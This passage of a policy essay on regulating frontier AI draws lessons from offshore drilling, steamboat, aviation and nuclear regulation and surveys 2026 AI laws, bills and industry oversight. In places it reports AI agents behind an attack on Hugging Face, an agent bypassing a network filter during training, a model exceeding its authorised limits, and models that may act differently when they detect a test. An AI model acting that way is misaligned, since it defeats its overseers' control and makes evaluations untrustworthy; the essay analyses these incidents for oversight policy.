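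There are good reasons to doubt the dual-mandate explanation. MMS already kept revenue collection in a separate programme, while leasing, permits and enforcement shared one. The department's first step, moving the revenue collectors out, removed the people who had least to do with the inspectors. The Pacific region had the same dual mandate, yet it inspected often and without warning. Defenders of the dual-mandate explanation can reply that the money and the pressure were in the Gulf. The agency's 2008 scandal over gifts, sex and drugs probably did not matter to the blowout. The commission's chief counsel found no evidence that ethical lapses had played any role, according to a passage that the blog Bud's Offshore Energy reproduces.

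Other agencies with dual mandates have also performed poorly. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress divided it in 1974 and gave the safety work to the NRC. Japan's NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. But separating the two roles does not guarantee safety. Congress removed the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) duty to promote aviation in 1996, and the FAA still certified the Boeing 737 MAX.

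A dual mandate makes neglect more likely because officials can easily count revenue and permits but not the blowouts they prevent. Splitting the agency changes what its officials count, but presidents, legislators and companies can still press the safety office to hurry. Government Executive's *Reorganization of Minerals Management Service raises doubts* (2010) reports that Reilly questioned whether dividing MMS went far enough, because the tax collectors and the inspectors would still work for the same department. Pressure also returns as people forget the disaster. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* describes the public and politicians turning back to cheaper energy and higher oil revenue as concern about the spill declined.

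The commission therefore asked Congress to create an independent safety authority, whose head would serve a fixed term that outlasted any one administration, and to fund offshore regulation from fees on the industry. The department finished splitting MMS in October 2011, but the new safety and leasing bureaus both stayed within the department.

### Steamboats before and after the inspectors

Steamboats had no federal regulator at first. Congress discussed a safety bill in 1824 but did not pass it. On 25 April 1838 all four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, and newspapers reported about 150 people killed or missing. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law that summer.

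The Act of 1838 required steamboat owners to have their boats inspected but did not define a safe boiler. District judges, who knew little about engines, appointed the inspectors, and each inspector applied his own standard. The law sensibly barred people with a financial interest in building steamboats from serving as inspectors. Since most people who understood boilers had such an interest, judges had trouble finding qualified inspectors.

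In July 1852 the *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson River while racing a rival. It had about 500 people aboard and two lifeboats, and at least 70 died. Congress passed a much stronger law 33 days later, but lawmakers had been working on the subject before the fire. Alfred Guthrie, an engineer from Illinois, had inspected some 200 boats at his own expense to find out why boilers exploded, and his findings helped shape the law.

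| | Act of 1838 | Act of 1852 | Act of 1871 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Local, chosen by judges | Still local, with detailed procedures | Federal, with uniform qualifications |
| Boilers | "Safe", without a definition | Approved materials, a pressure test and a maximum pressure | Updated specifications |
| Crew | No licences | Licences for pilots and engineers | Licences for captains and other officers too |
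| Passengers | "Suitable" lifesaving equipment | A set number of lifeboats and life preservers | Limits on the number aboard |

The biggest change between the steamboat laws of 1838 and 1852 was that the second gave all inspectors the same test. They filled a boiler with water and raised the pressure. Because water barely compresses, a weak boiler would leak or crack without exploding, and a boiler that held had shown it could withstand that pressure. AI has no comparable test, because a model that behaves well in an evaluation may behave differently in use.

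Steamboats became safer after 1852, but disasters continued. In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis with a badly repaired boiler and more than 2,400 people aboard, far beyond its capacity. Higher estimates put the death toll above 1,700. The poor repair broke existing law, but corrupt and patchy local enforcement let the boat sail. The 1852 Act also regulated machinery but did little about racing and overcrowding. Congress created a central Steamboat Inspection Service in 1871, 33 years after the first steamboat safety Act.

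The steamboat case weakens the sceptic's argument, because Congress neglected the danger for decades when no agency existed to regulate it, despite having plenty of evidence. But boiler explosions were frequent, and each was small enough for the country to survive and learn from, so legislators could write a vague law, watch it fail and write another. A government that expects a rare and very large disaster needs its first law to be closer to the 1852 law.

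### Who can do what about frontier AI

Frontier AI now has regulators, but as of 4 December 2026 no single body has the powers over it that the NRC has over reactors. The table shows what the main bodies can do.

| Body | What it can do | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Compel: demand documents, test models, order changes or withdrawal; the Commission can fine | In force |
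| US Commerce Department | Compel: restrict access to models through export controls | Used in June, then lifted |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Compel: demand documents, act against unfair or deceptive practices | Inquiry under way |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test models that companies agree to share | Operating, without powers over companies |
| California | Receive incident reports and penalise breaches of its transparency law | In force |
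| New York | Receive incident reports and penalise breaches | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Require independent audits | Not yet in force |

The EU comes closest to having an established regulator. Its AI Office is part of the European Commission, which can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model or order the company to withdraw it from the European market, although the exemption for testing before release limits the Commission's reach.

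The UK's institute has technical staff and access to leading models, but it could not stop a release even if its tests went badly.

American states have acted before Congress. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make the largest developers publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to state officials (Ramzanali and Lenhart, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, 2026). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Like the Act of 1838, both laws largely let companies decide for themselves what level of safety is enough. Illinois will soon go further by requiring independent auditors, and California will soon begin to oversee organisations that verify AI risks.

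The federal government has mostly improvised. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Ramzanali and Lenhart write that officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. On 29 September six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight (AP, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). There is no legal penalty for breaking it. The next day an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The FTC can make companies hand over records, but its main law concerns unfair and deceptive business practices, and it has no power to license models.

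### The bills before Congress

The main bills differ most in when officials could step in. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Because this power includes internal use, it could cover tests like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, which the AI Kill Switch Act might not cover.

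The Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order AI systems slowed or shut down after certain incidents. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would cover a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, the revenue test would exempt a new model until it had a year of sales, by which time its developer would probably have replaced it. If the final text counts revenue by product line instead of by model, a new model in an established line could be covered from its release.

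The fine for defying an emergency order would be $20 million a day. A company that earned $500 million a year from its system would take in about $1.4 million a day, so the fine would be ruinous. One that earned $50 billion a year would take in about $137 million a day and could treat the fine as a cost of business, at least for a while.

Two other proposals would restrict releases much more. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid the release of superintelligent systems and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter plan, not yet introduced as a bill, would require high-risk systems to pass tests in government facilities and win federal approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

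None of these bills is close to certain to pass. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Trump can still veto their bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than the Act. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes.

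### Lessons that need an agency

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. The United States has no frontier AI agency to capture, so advice on rotating inspectors or limiting gifts is not yet useful there. AI companies instead influence the people who write the law. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a draft bill that Anthropic privately shared with lawmakers. It would have overridden some state laws and set such a high bar for blocking a dangerous model that critics doubted anyone would ever use the power. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of it. Companies have every right to propose laws, and legislators need their technical knowledge. But influence over a law can last longer than influence over an inspector, because the law determines what every later inspector may do.

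Decay over time is also possible only in an agency that already exists. MMS was using out-of-date inspection checklists, and in 2010 it had still not solved the communication problems that a consultant identified in 2006. A new agency would instead lack experienced inspectors and settled procedures, as the judges found after 1838.

Old laws can decay too, and that part of the lesson applies now because the United States is relying on old laws to govern AI. Ramzanali and Lenhart call the result "regulatory debt", by analogy with the hasty patches that programmers must eventually clean up. In 1974 Congress adopted privacy principles for federal agencies but left companies out, and in later decades it filled the gaps one sector or scandal at a time. For example, it passed a law on video rental records after a reporter found out what a Supreme Court nominee had been watching. Using export controls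 to regulate AI models is another patch, since Congress wrote them mainly to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreigners.

Having no agency also removes a source of warnings. The Congressional Research Service's *Reorganization of the Minerals Management Service* notes that the Interior Department's inspector general and the Government Accountability Office had reported problems at MMS before the Macondo spill. Officials had begun making changes in response, but too late to prevent it. The United States has no frontier AI regulator to audit, so neglect of frontier AI there will leave fewer such reports to act on.

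### Lessons that become design advice

The advice to separate promotion from safety is easiest to follow before an agency exists. The FRONTIER Act would give its emergency power to the Commerce Secretary, whose department exists largely to promote American business. Commerce already has a similar conflict over advanced chips, because it both licenses sales to China and polices them. Lau and colleagues describe criticism from both political parties of how it has handled these roles. The Kill Switch Act would instead rely on Homeland Security, which has no duty to help AI companies grow. But Homeland Security has little experience regulating software developers, and its many other duties could crowd out attention to a rare danger.

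Europe has this conflict too. The AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models but also has a mission to support European AI, and the Commission helps pay for the supercomputers that European developers use. The same kind of conflict troubled MMS, though it does not mean that the office will favour industry.

Secure funding would protect a safety agency from budget cuts during the long periods between disasters. Graham and Reilly pointed to the NRC, which relies almost entirely on fees from the companies it regulates, and charter fees would fund Jayapal's proposed authority. But an agency that earns money from each approval has a reason to approve more. American drug companies have paid fees for the review of new medicines since 1992, and in return the Food and Drug Administration agreed to targets for the speed of its decisions. A fixed annual charge on each large developer would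 avoid the incentive to approve more.

MMS could refuse a permit or close a facility, but it often failed to do so. It did close one facility the day after an operator ignored an engineer's refusal. At Macondo, though, only hours passed between the misread test and the explosion, so an emergency order would have come too late. Months earlier, MMS could have refused to approve the well without a sound plan for cementing and testing it. An "imminent" risk would have been hard to show at that point, as it would have been at Fukushima in 2008. AI legislation that provides only for emergency shutdowns would therefore miss most of the period in which neglect occurs. A routine power to withhold permission would cover that period, but it would also delay many harmless models.

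### A new agency or existing law

Existing law can work quickly. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June without waiting for Congress, whereas the EU took more than five years to go from proposing a new law to having the power to fine. Existing agencies also understand their own fields. A bank supervisor, for example, can judge better than a new AI office what a faulty model could do to a bank. Horowitz and Kahn also favour using existing law and agencies.

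The June episode also illustrates the weakness of this approach. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider such presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than regulation under statutes. Companies could not easily tell how to satisfy the government, and a later president could ignore the same danger without explanation. Export controls also govern who gets access to a model, so they do little about agents that break out of a test inside the developer's own systems. Ramzanali and Lenhart conclude that Congress should create an expert agency. They add that even industry self-regulation in finance depends on a federal agency with statutory powers.

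The case for a new agency is strongest for loss of control and dangerous internal testing, which no existing agency clearly covers. It is weaker for biological weapons or bank failures, where agencies already have staff and powers and mainly need better technical advice. A new agency would also take time to set up. Dividing the Minerals Management Service took more than 16 months, even though its staff, offices and legal powers already existed.

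A new agency may also stay focused on whatever worried people when it was founded. The Interior Department created MMS in 1982, after a scandal over the government's failure to collect oil royalties, and MMS paid close attention to revenue for the rest of its existence. If an AI agency is founded after the break-ins of 2026, requiring it to review all the main dangers every few years, whether or not there has been an incident, would help keep it from attending only to cybersecurity.

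The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would halt advanced AI development until an agency exists. Delay in Congress now does AI companies little harm, but under the bill they would have a strong reason to want an agency soon, though not necessarily a powerful one.

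## Expertise held by the companies being regulated

A new AI agency would have to learn most of what it knows about frontier models from the companies that build them. Officials who regulated reactors, rigs and airliners often didn't understand the machines either. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) took its drilling standards from the oil industry's main lobbyist, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees approve much of the 737 MAX on its behalf. This weakens the sceptics' argument that the history of those industries doesn't apply to AI because officials there understood the technology.

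A company may know something about its product that the regulator does not, or nobody may fully understand the product, including the people who built it. Subpoenas, inspections and penalties for concealment can bring out hidden knowledge, but they don't help when nobody has the answer. Missing knowledge calls for research, wide safety margins and containment. A regulator who confuses the two problems may collect many documents that do not contain the answer, or pay for years of research into something a company engineer could have explained.

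### How the FAA relied on Boeing

For decades the FAA has let manufacturers' employees do part of its checking, because the engineers who design an aircraft know it best and the agency could never hire enough people to check everything itself. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, some of its employees served as "authorized representatives", who stayed on Boeing's payroll and judged for the FAA whether parts of the design met the rules. About 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 Boeing employees in the programme.

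The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down automatically when a sensor showed it pointing too high. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used the reading from only one. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a false reading set off the software more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018, and four times on the Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed the following March. The two crashes killed 346 people.

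Boeing first designed MCAS to move the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so that the software would also work at low speed. FAA test pilots knew of the change, but key FAA certification engineers did not. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, later found that Boeing had not fully described when MCAS would activate or how far it could push the nose down, according to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*.

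Boeing had a commercial reason to make the software sound minor. It wanted airlines to be able to move pilots to the MAX without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required it. In 2013 an authorized representative agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, which would avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra training. In March 2016 the FAA approved Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

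In a Boeing simulator test, one of the company's own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and he judged the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test, and no rule required it to.

Within Boeing, knowledge about MCAS was scattered among people who did not put it together. In June 2016 an authorized representative asked colleagues what would happen if the sensor gave a false reading, and an engineer wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. The representative did not pass the question on to the FAA. The House committee also found that the project's chief engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it.

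The committee's report, written by Democratic staff, blames "regulatory capture" at the FAA. The international panel used milder language but agreed on the main points. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge the work it had delegated, and that people in the programme had faced "undue pressures". The documents submitted for certification did not evaluate MCAS as a complete system, according to Shepardson and Freed (2019), in *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*. The panel still thought that delegation need not compromise safety if the FAA stayed properly involved, as AVweb's *Review Panel* explains.

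FAA managers sometimes overruled their own experts, so more expertise would not have solved everything. The committee documented cases in which the agency's specialists judged a Boeing design potentially unsafe but their managers sided with the company. In a draft staff survey from 2020, 43 per cent of respondents thought the FAA delegated too much certification work to industry, and 49 per cent thought safety concerns would go unaddressed.

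### An estimate of fifteen more crashes

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA sent airlines an emergency directive on how pilots should respond if the stabiliser moved by itself. An FAA manager had removed the only mention of MCAS from the draft. The agency later said an unfamiliar name might have confused pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the directive left pilots without a proper understanding of the system and required no training on it. Most MAX pilots first learned of MCAS when Boeing described it to airlines on 10 November.

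In December 2018 the FAA estimated that the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing left the software unchanged. The agency assumed that the fleet would be some 4,800 planes flying over 45 years, and that 99 crews out of 100 would respond correctly to a false activation. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the public did not learn of the estimate until the committee released it a year later.

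The decision looks less reckless when the estimate is spread over time. Fifteen crashes in 216,000 plane-years is one per 14,400 plane-years. Roughly 300 MAX planes were flying that winter, which adds up to about 110 plane-years over the 132 days between the two crashes, so the FAA's estimate implied a less than 1 per cent chance of another crash in that period. Since another crash did happen, either the agency was very unlucky or its estimate was far too low.

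The second explanation is much more likely. The assumption about pilots was the weakest part of the calculation, and the FAA made it without the simulator result that Boeing had kept to itself. American accident investigators later noted that Boeing's four-second assumption ignored the many alarms that would sound at once. An agency can calculate carefully and still get a wrong answer if only the company has a fact that the calculation depends on.

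By the definitions used at the start, the decision to keep the MAX flying was closer to honest misjudgement than to neglect, since officials estimated the risk and acted on the result. The neglect came earlier, during certification, when the FAA did not examine how the finished software worked. Congress changed the law in December 2020 to require manufacturers to disclose information about safety-critical systems and the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf. By then the FAA had also brought in an independent board of specialists to check Boeing's redesign of MCAS, as the agency's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes. Outside experts can therefore fill a gap in an agency's knowledge, though here they arrived after two crashes.

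### What is different about AI

Expertise was concentrated in private companies before AI, and the 737 MAX shows that this can cause regulation to fail even when the regulator has 60 years of experience and the power to ground any airliner. When it comes to hidden knowledge, aviation and AI differ mainly in how much is hidden from regulators.

FAA and Boeing engineers earned broadly similar salaries, but the pay gap in AI is large. Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised salaries of up to about £145,000 (roughly $190,000), while stock awards at OpenAI reportedly averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Public testing bodies are also small. The British institute had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025 and more than 100 technical staff. The EU AI Office had about 125 people for all its work, including testing. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American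 testing body, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that training GPT-4, now several generations old, cost more than $100 million, which is more than the British institute's annual budget.

These figures overstate the handicap, because testing a model costs far less than building one. Britain has recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind who accepted lower pay for public work. Testers also have an advantage over aircraft inspectors because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once without hurting anyone if it fails, provided the computers are properly isolated. However, more money would not give testers access to versions that the company has not released.

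A bigger difference from the 737 MAX case is that AI developers themselves lack knowledge of how their products work. Boeing engineers could have quickly found out what a faulty sensor would do to MCAS, because people had written each of its instructions. AI developers write the program that trains a model, but the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that the training adjusts. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that developers do not understand how their own AI creations work, and that this concern is justified.

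The July attack on Hugging Face involved both problems. When Hugging Face disclosed it, OpenAI had not yet worked out whether its agents were responsible, so even an official with unlimited legal powers could not have learned this from the company. But OpenAI's records contained the agents' messages, and METR was later able to reconstruct much of what had happened from the evidence. A rule requiring companies to monitor and read such records would have helped more than a rule requiring them to disclose what they already knew.

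A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, as some cars have been designed to do. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted installing software in about 11 million diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and reduce pollution until they were over. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, where some cars emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers knew what they had built, so the authorities could eventually punish the concealment.

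With AI, a developer can mislead the regulator without planning to. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the developer may be misled by the results and report them honestly. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from one set of automated checks. Such a remark does not prove that the model changed its behaviour, and a model could also recognise a test without mentioning it. The West Virginia method of comparing test results with behaviour in ordinary use is still useful, but testers need records of how customers and the company's own staff use the model.

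The lesson from the 737 MAX therefore applies more strongly to AI. Disclosure rules, the usual advice, are still worth having, but they would reveal a smaller share of what a regulator needs to know than in aviation.

### Reactor operators who inspect one another

The nuclear industry found a way to use private expertise for public safety. In December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks about every two years. Many of the inspectors are on loan from other companies' plants, so they know the work and are hard to fool. The team watches operators, reviews maintenance records and grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The institute reveals the grades at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, where a poor grade is embarrassing.

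A poor grade also costs a utility money, because the utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, considers the grades when it sets premiums. The insurer requires its members to belong to INPO. NRC inspectors can read INPO's reports, but the public cannot, and a federal appeals court upheld this secrecy in 1992. The argument for secrecy is that plant staff speak more freely to colleagues than to people who might publish what they hear.

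Plants ran more reliably and had fewer emergency shutdowns in the decades after 1979. The NRC tightened its own rules in the same period, so nobody can say how much of this was due to INPO. Individual cases, such as the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, are more informative. INPO criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board, and the company's top executives left. Joseph Rees, who published a history of the institute in 1994, called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet" because utilities listened to INPO for fear of what the NRC would do if they did not.

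Two sets of inspectors can still miss the same danger. In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving less than a centimetre of lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC had wanted the plant inspected earlier but had agreed to let it run for some weeks longer.

AI companies lack some of what made INPO possible. American utilities in 1979 mostly held regional monopolies, so they could treat an inspector from another utility as a colleague, but an OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic could pass its secrets to a competitor. Utilities also believed that one more serious accident could close every reactor in the country. AI developers have some reason to fear that one company's accident would hurt them all, since the FTC is investigating several leading companies at once, but a developer might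 also expect to gain customers from a rival's disaster. An AI inspectorate in the United States would lack the backing of a regulator, which INPO had from the NRC.

### Who checks the AI companies

Companies and officials proposed or tried several forms of outside checking in 2026. The table compares them with INPO on who can refuse inspectors access and who learns what the inspectors saw.

| Arrangement | Who can refuse access | Who learns the result |
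|---|---|---|
| INPO's plant inspections | Operators, at the price of their insurance | The operator, its peers, the insurer and the NRC |
| Industry body proposed by Demis Hassabis | Developers at first; later, none that wants to sell in the United States | The body and the federal agencies that test with it |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Any company, without legal penalty | The company's management and a committee of its board |
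| Proposed mutual insurer | Any developer that does not join, unless a law requires it to | The insurer and, through peer review, other members |
| Evaluators inside companies | The developer | The evaluators, and the public after the developer's redactions |
| METR's investigation of the July attack | OpenAI | METR, and the public through its published findings |
| A developer's own pause | No outsider has a right of access | The public, if the developer announces it |

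In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokers under the SEC's supervision. The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models* reports that industry would provide most of the money, so that the body could pay for top specialists and computing. It would update its tests every quarter at first, and eventually write tests that developers had not seen, so that they could not train their models to pass. Developers would submit models voluntarily up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States.

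Unseen tests are a good defence against a company that prepares its model for the test. They help less against a model that can tell it is being tested, although Hassabis also wants tests for signs of deception. The 30-day window has a larger gap, since it would miss internal tests like the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

FINRA also has about 3,300 member firms, so it can expel one without losing much in fees. An AI body would depend on perhaps six, each paying a large part of its budget. Under Hassabis's plan, independent experts would hold a majority on the board, which should help. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan, and that Amodei preferred a federal agency like the FAA with legal power to block unsafe models. The FAA had that power over the MAX but lacked an accurate picture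 of MCAS, so the agency Amodei preferred would need its own testers as well as a veto.

The Trump administration was considering a body of the same kind that month, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). It would have reported to the SEC, according to a Chinese summary of the same news, Wallstreetcn's *报道：美国考虑设立类似FINRA的监管机构，来审查顶尖AI模型*. The NRC could judge whether INPO was doing its job because it knew reactors, but the SEC's expertise is in securities, so it would have trouble telling a lenient AI test from a strict one.

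The White House accord of September took a lighter approach. A committee of the company's own board reads the outside auditors' reports and enforces repairs, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Repairs therefore depend on the company's willingness to make them.

Before 2008, the banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's had given its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to private verifiers for AI because developers would likewise choose them. It prefers the model of American car insurance, in which insurers fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles and want accurate results because they pay the claims. Illinois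 has ordered annual independent audits starting in 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*.

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer that frontier developers would own together. It would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool safety research. Kvist co-founded a company that insures AI risks and Trout works there, so both have a stake in the idea, but the nuclear industry's experience supports part of it. Sharing liability could also make rivals care about one another's safety (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). Large American law firms compete hard and still insure one another through mutuals.

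*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) draws on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which American nuclear operators share liability for accidents. Each reactor now carries $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident at any of them costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. There are about 95 reactors, so the pool is roughly $16 billion. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that Fukushima would cost 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion, so the American pool would cover less than a tenth of such an accident. Operators have a financial reason to watch one another up to the limit, but much less reason to worry about losses beyond it. Stetler proposes that the federal government reinsure the largest AI losses, which would compensate victims but not fix this weakness.

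Very little insurance for AI failures is available so far. Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models covers at most $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, although the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. AIG and two other insurers have asked state regulators to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. Insurers' greatest fear, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, is that a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

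Insurers test a model before they cover it, so they learn some of what only the developer knew. They cannot price risks that nobody knows about, but their reluctance to offer cover is still useful evidence, because they lose money if they misjudge the risk.

In September Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026). This arrangement comes closest to INPO's inspections, and it covers internal testing, which checks before release miss. In eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR was able to measure something no outsider had measured before, but Anthropic decided how much of the evidence readers could see.

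METR's investigation of the July attack went further in public, and its findings came out about six weeks after the attack. But OpenAI could have refused to cooperate. After an air crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena records, and it publishes its findings even if the manufacturer objects. No American body has that role for AI, so outsiders are most likely to investigate incidents at the companies that are most open about them.

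Developers are the first to know when something has gone wrong, and in 2026 some paused work as a result. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had halted part of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

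On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in a training run bypassed a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. Reuters reported that the company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

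The pauses are better evidence of serious concern than any signed statement, since they slowed companies that are racing each other. No public agency could have acted as fast. But OpenAI decided alone what to stop and when its precautions were good enough to start again, and it had to stop again within weeks. Competition also makes companies less willing to pause. In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

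Outsiders hear about the pauses that happen, but never about the warnings that managers consider and set aside. At Boeing, the warning that mattered was a question an authorized representative asked in 2016 about a faulty sensor. The representative accepted a colleague's wrong answer, and the FAA never heard the question. Tam notes that Connecticut has adopted rules on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection in AI companies, and California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks. Such protection doesn't require an expert agency or agreement on how to test a model, but it works only if the person with the doubt realises it is worth reporting.

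## Disputed estimates of the risk

Well-informed people's estimates of how likely a frontier AI system is to fail differ by a factor of a thousand. Critics of the historical comparison argue that this disagreement sets AI apart from reactors and rockets. Regulators in those fields had agreed figures, they say, so it is fair to accuse them of neglect, whereas an official who hesitates over AI is only declining to take sides in a dispute among experts.

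But the agreed figures mostly came late. American nuclear engineers' estimates of failure rates once differed by far more than AI researchers' estimates of risk do now. When the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA's engineers and managers disagreed about the risk by a factor of a thousand. Governments signed the treaty to protect the ozone layer before scientists had settled what caused the hole in it.

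### Early guesses about reactors

In 1957 the Brookhaven National Laboratory told Congress that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. Experts whom the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) consulted put the chance at around one in a million per reactor-year, though the commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. Thomas Wellock (2021), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, describes the AEC's later attempts to improve on this work in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. In the mid-1960s Brookhaven repeated its study for larger reactors and estimated a worst case of perhaps 45,000 deaths. A contractor with very little operating data concluded that a major accident would happen at most once in 500 years of operation. A second attempt, which relied partly on judgment, put the chance between one in 100 million and one in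 10 quadrillion a year. Regulatory staff considered the estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish them.

Companies and regulators disagreed just as widely about individual safety systems. General Electric claimed that the chance of a reactor failing to shut down after a routine disturbance was less than one in 400 trillion. The AEC staff thought a shutdown system would fail about once in every 1,000 times it was needed, and experts in three countries gave figures between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the AEC, called the company's number "nonsense". The company's and the staff's figures differed by a factor of about 400 billion, even though engineers could at least partly test how often such systems failed.

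### How the Reactor Safety Study worked

Opponents of nuclear power often quoted Brookhaven's worst cases, and several AEC commissioners hoped that a study of probabilities would counter them. In 1972 the agency hired Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to lead one. The study took about 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. Congress had abolished the AEC by the time they finished, so the NRC published the work as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as the Rasmussen report.

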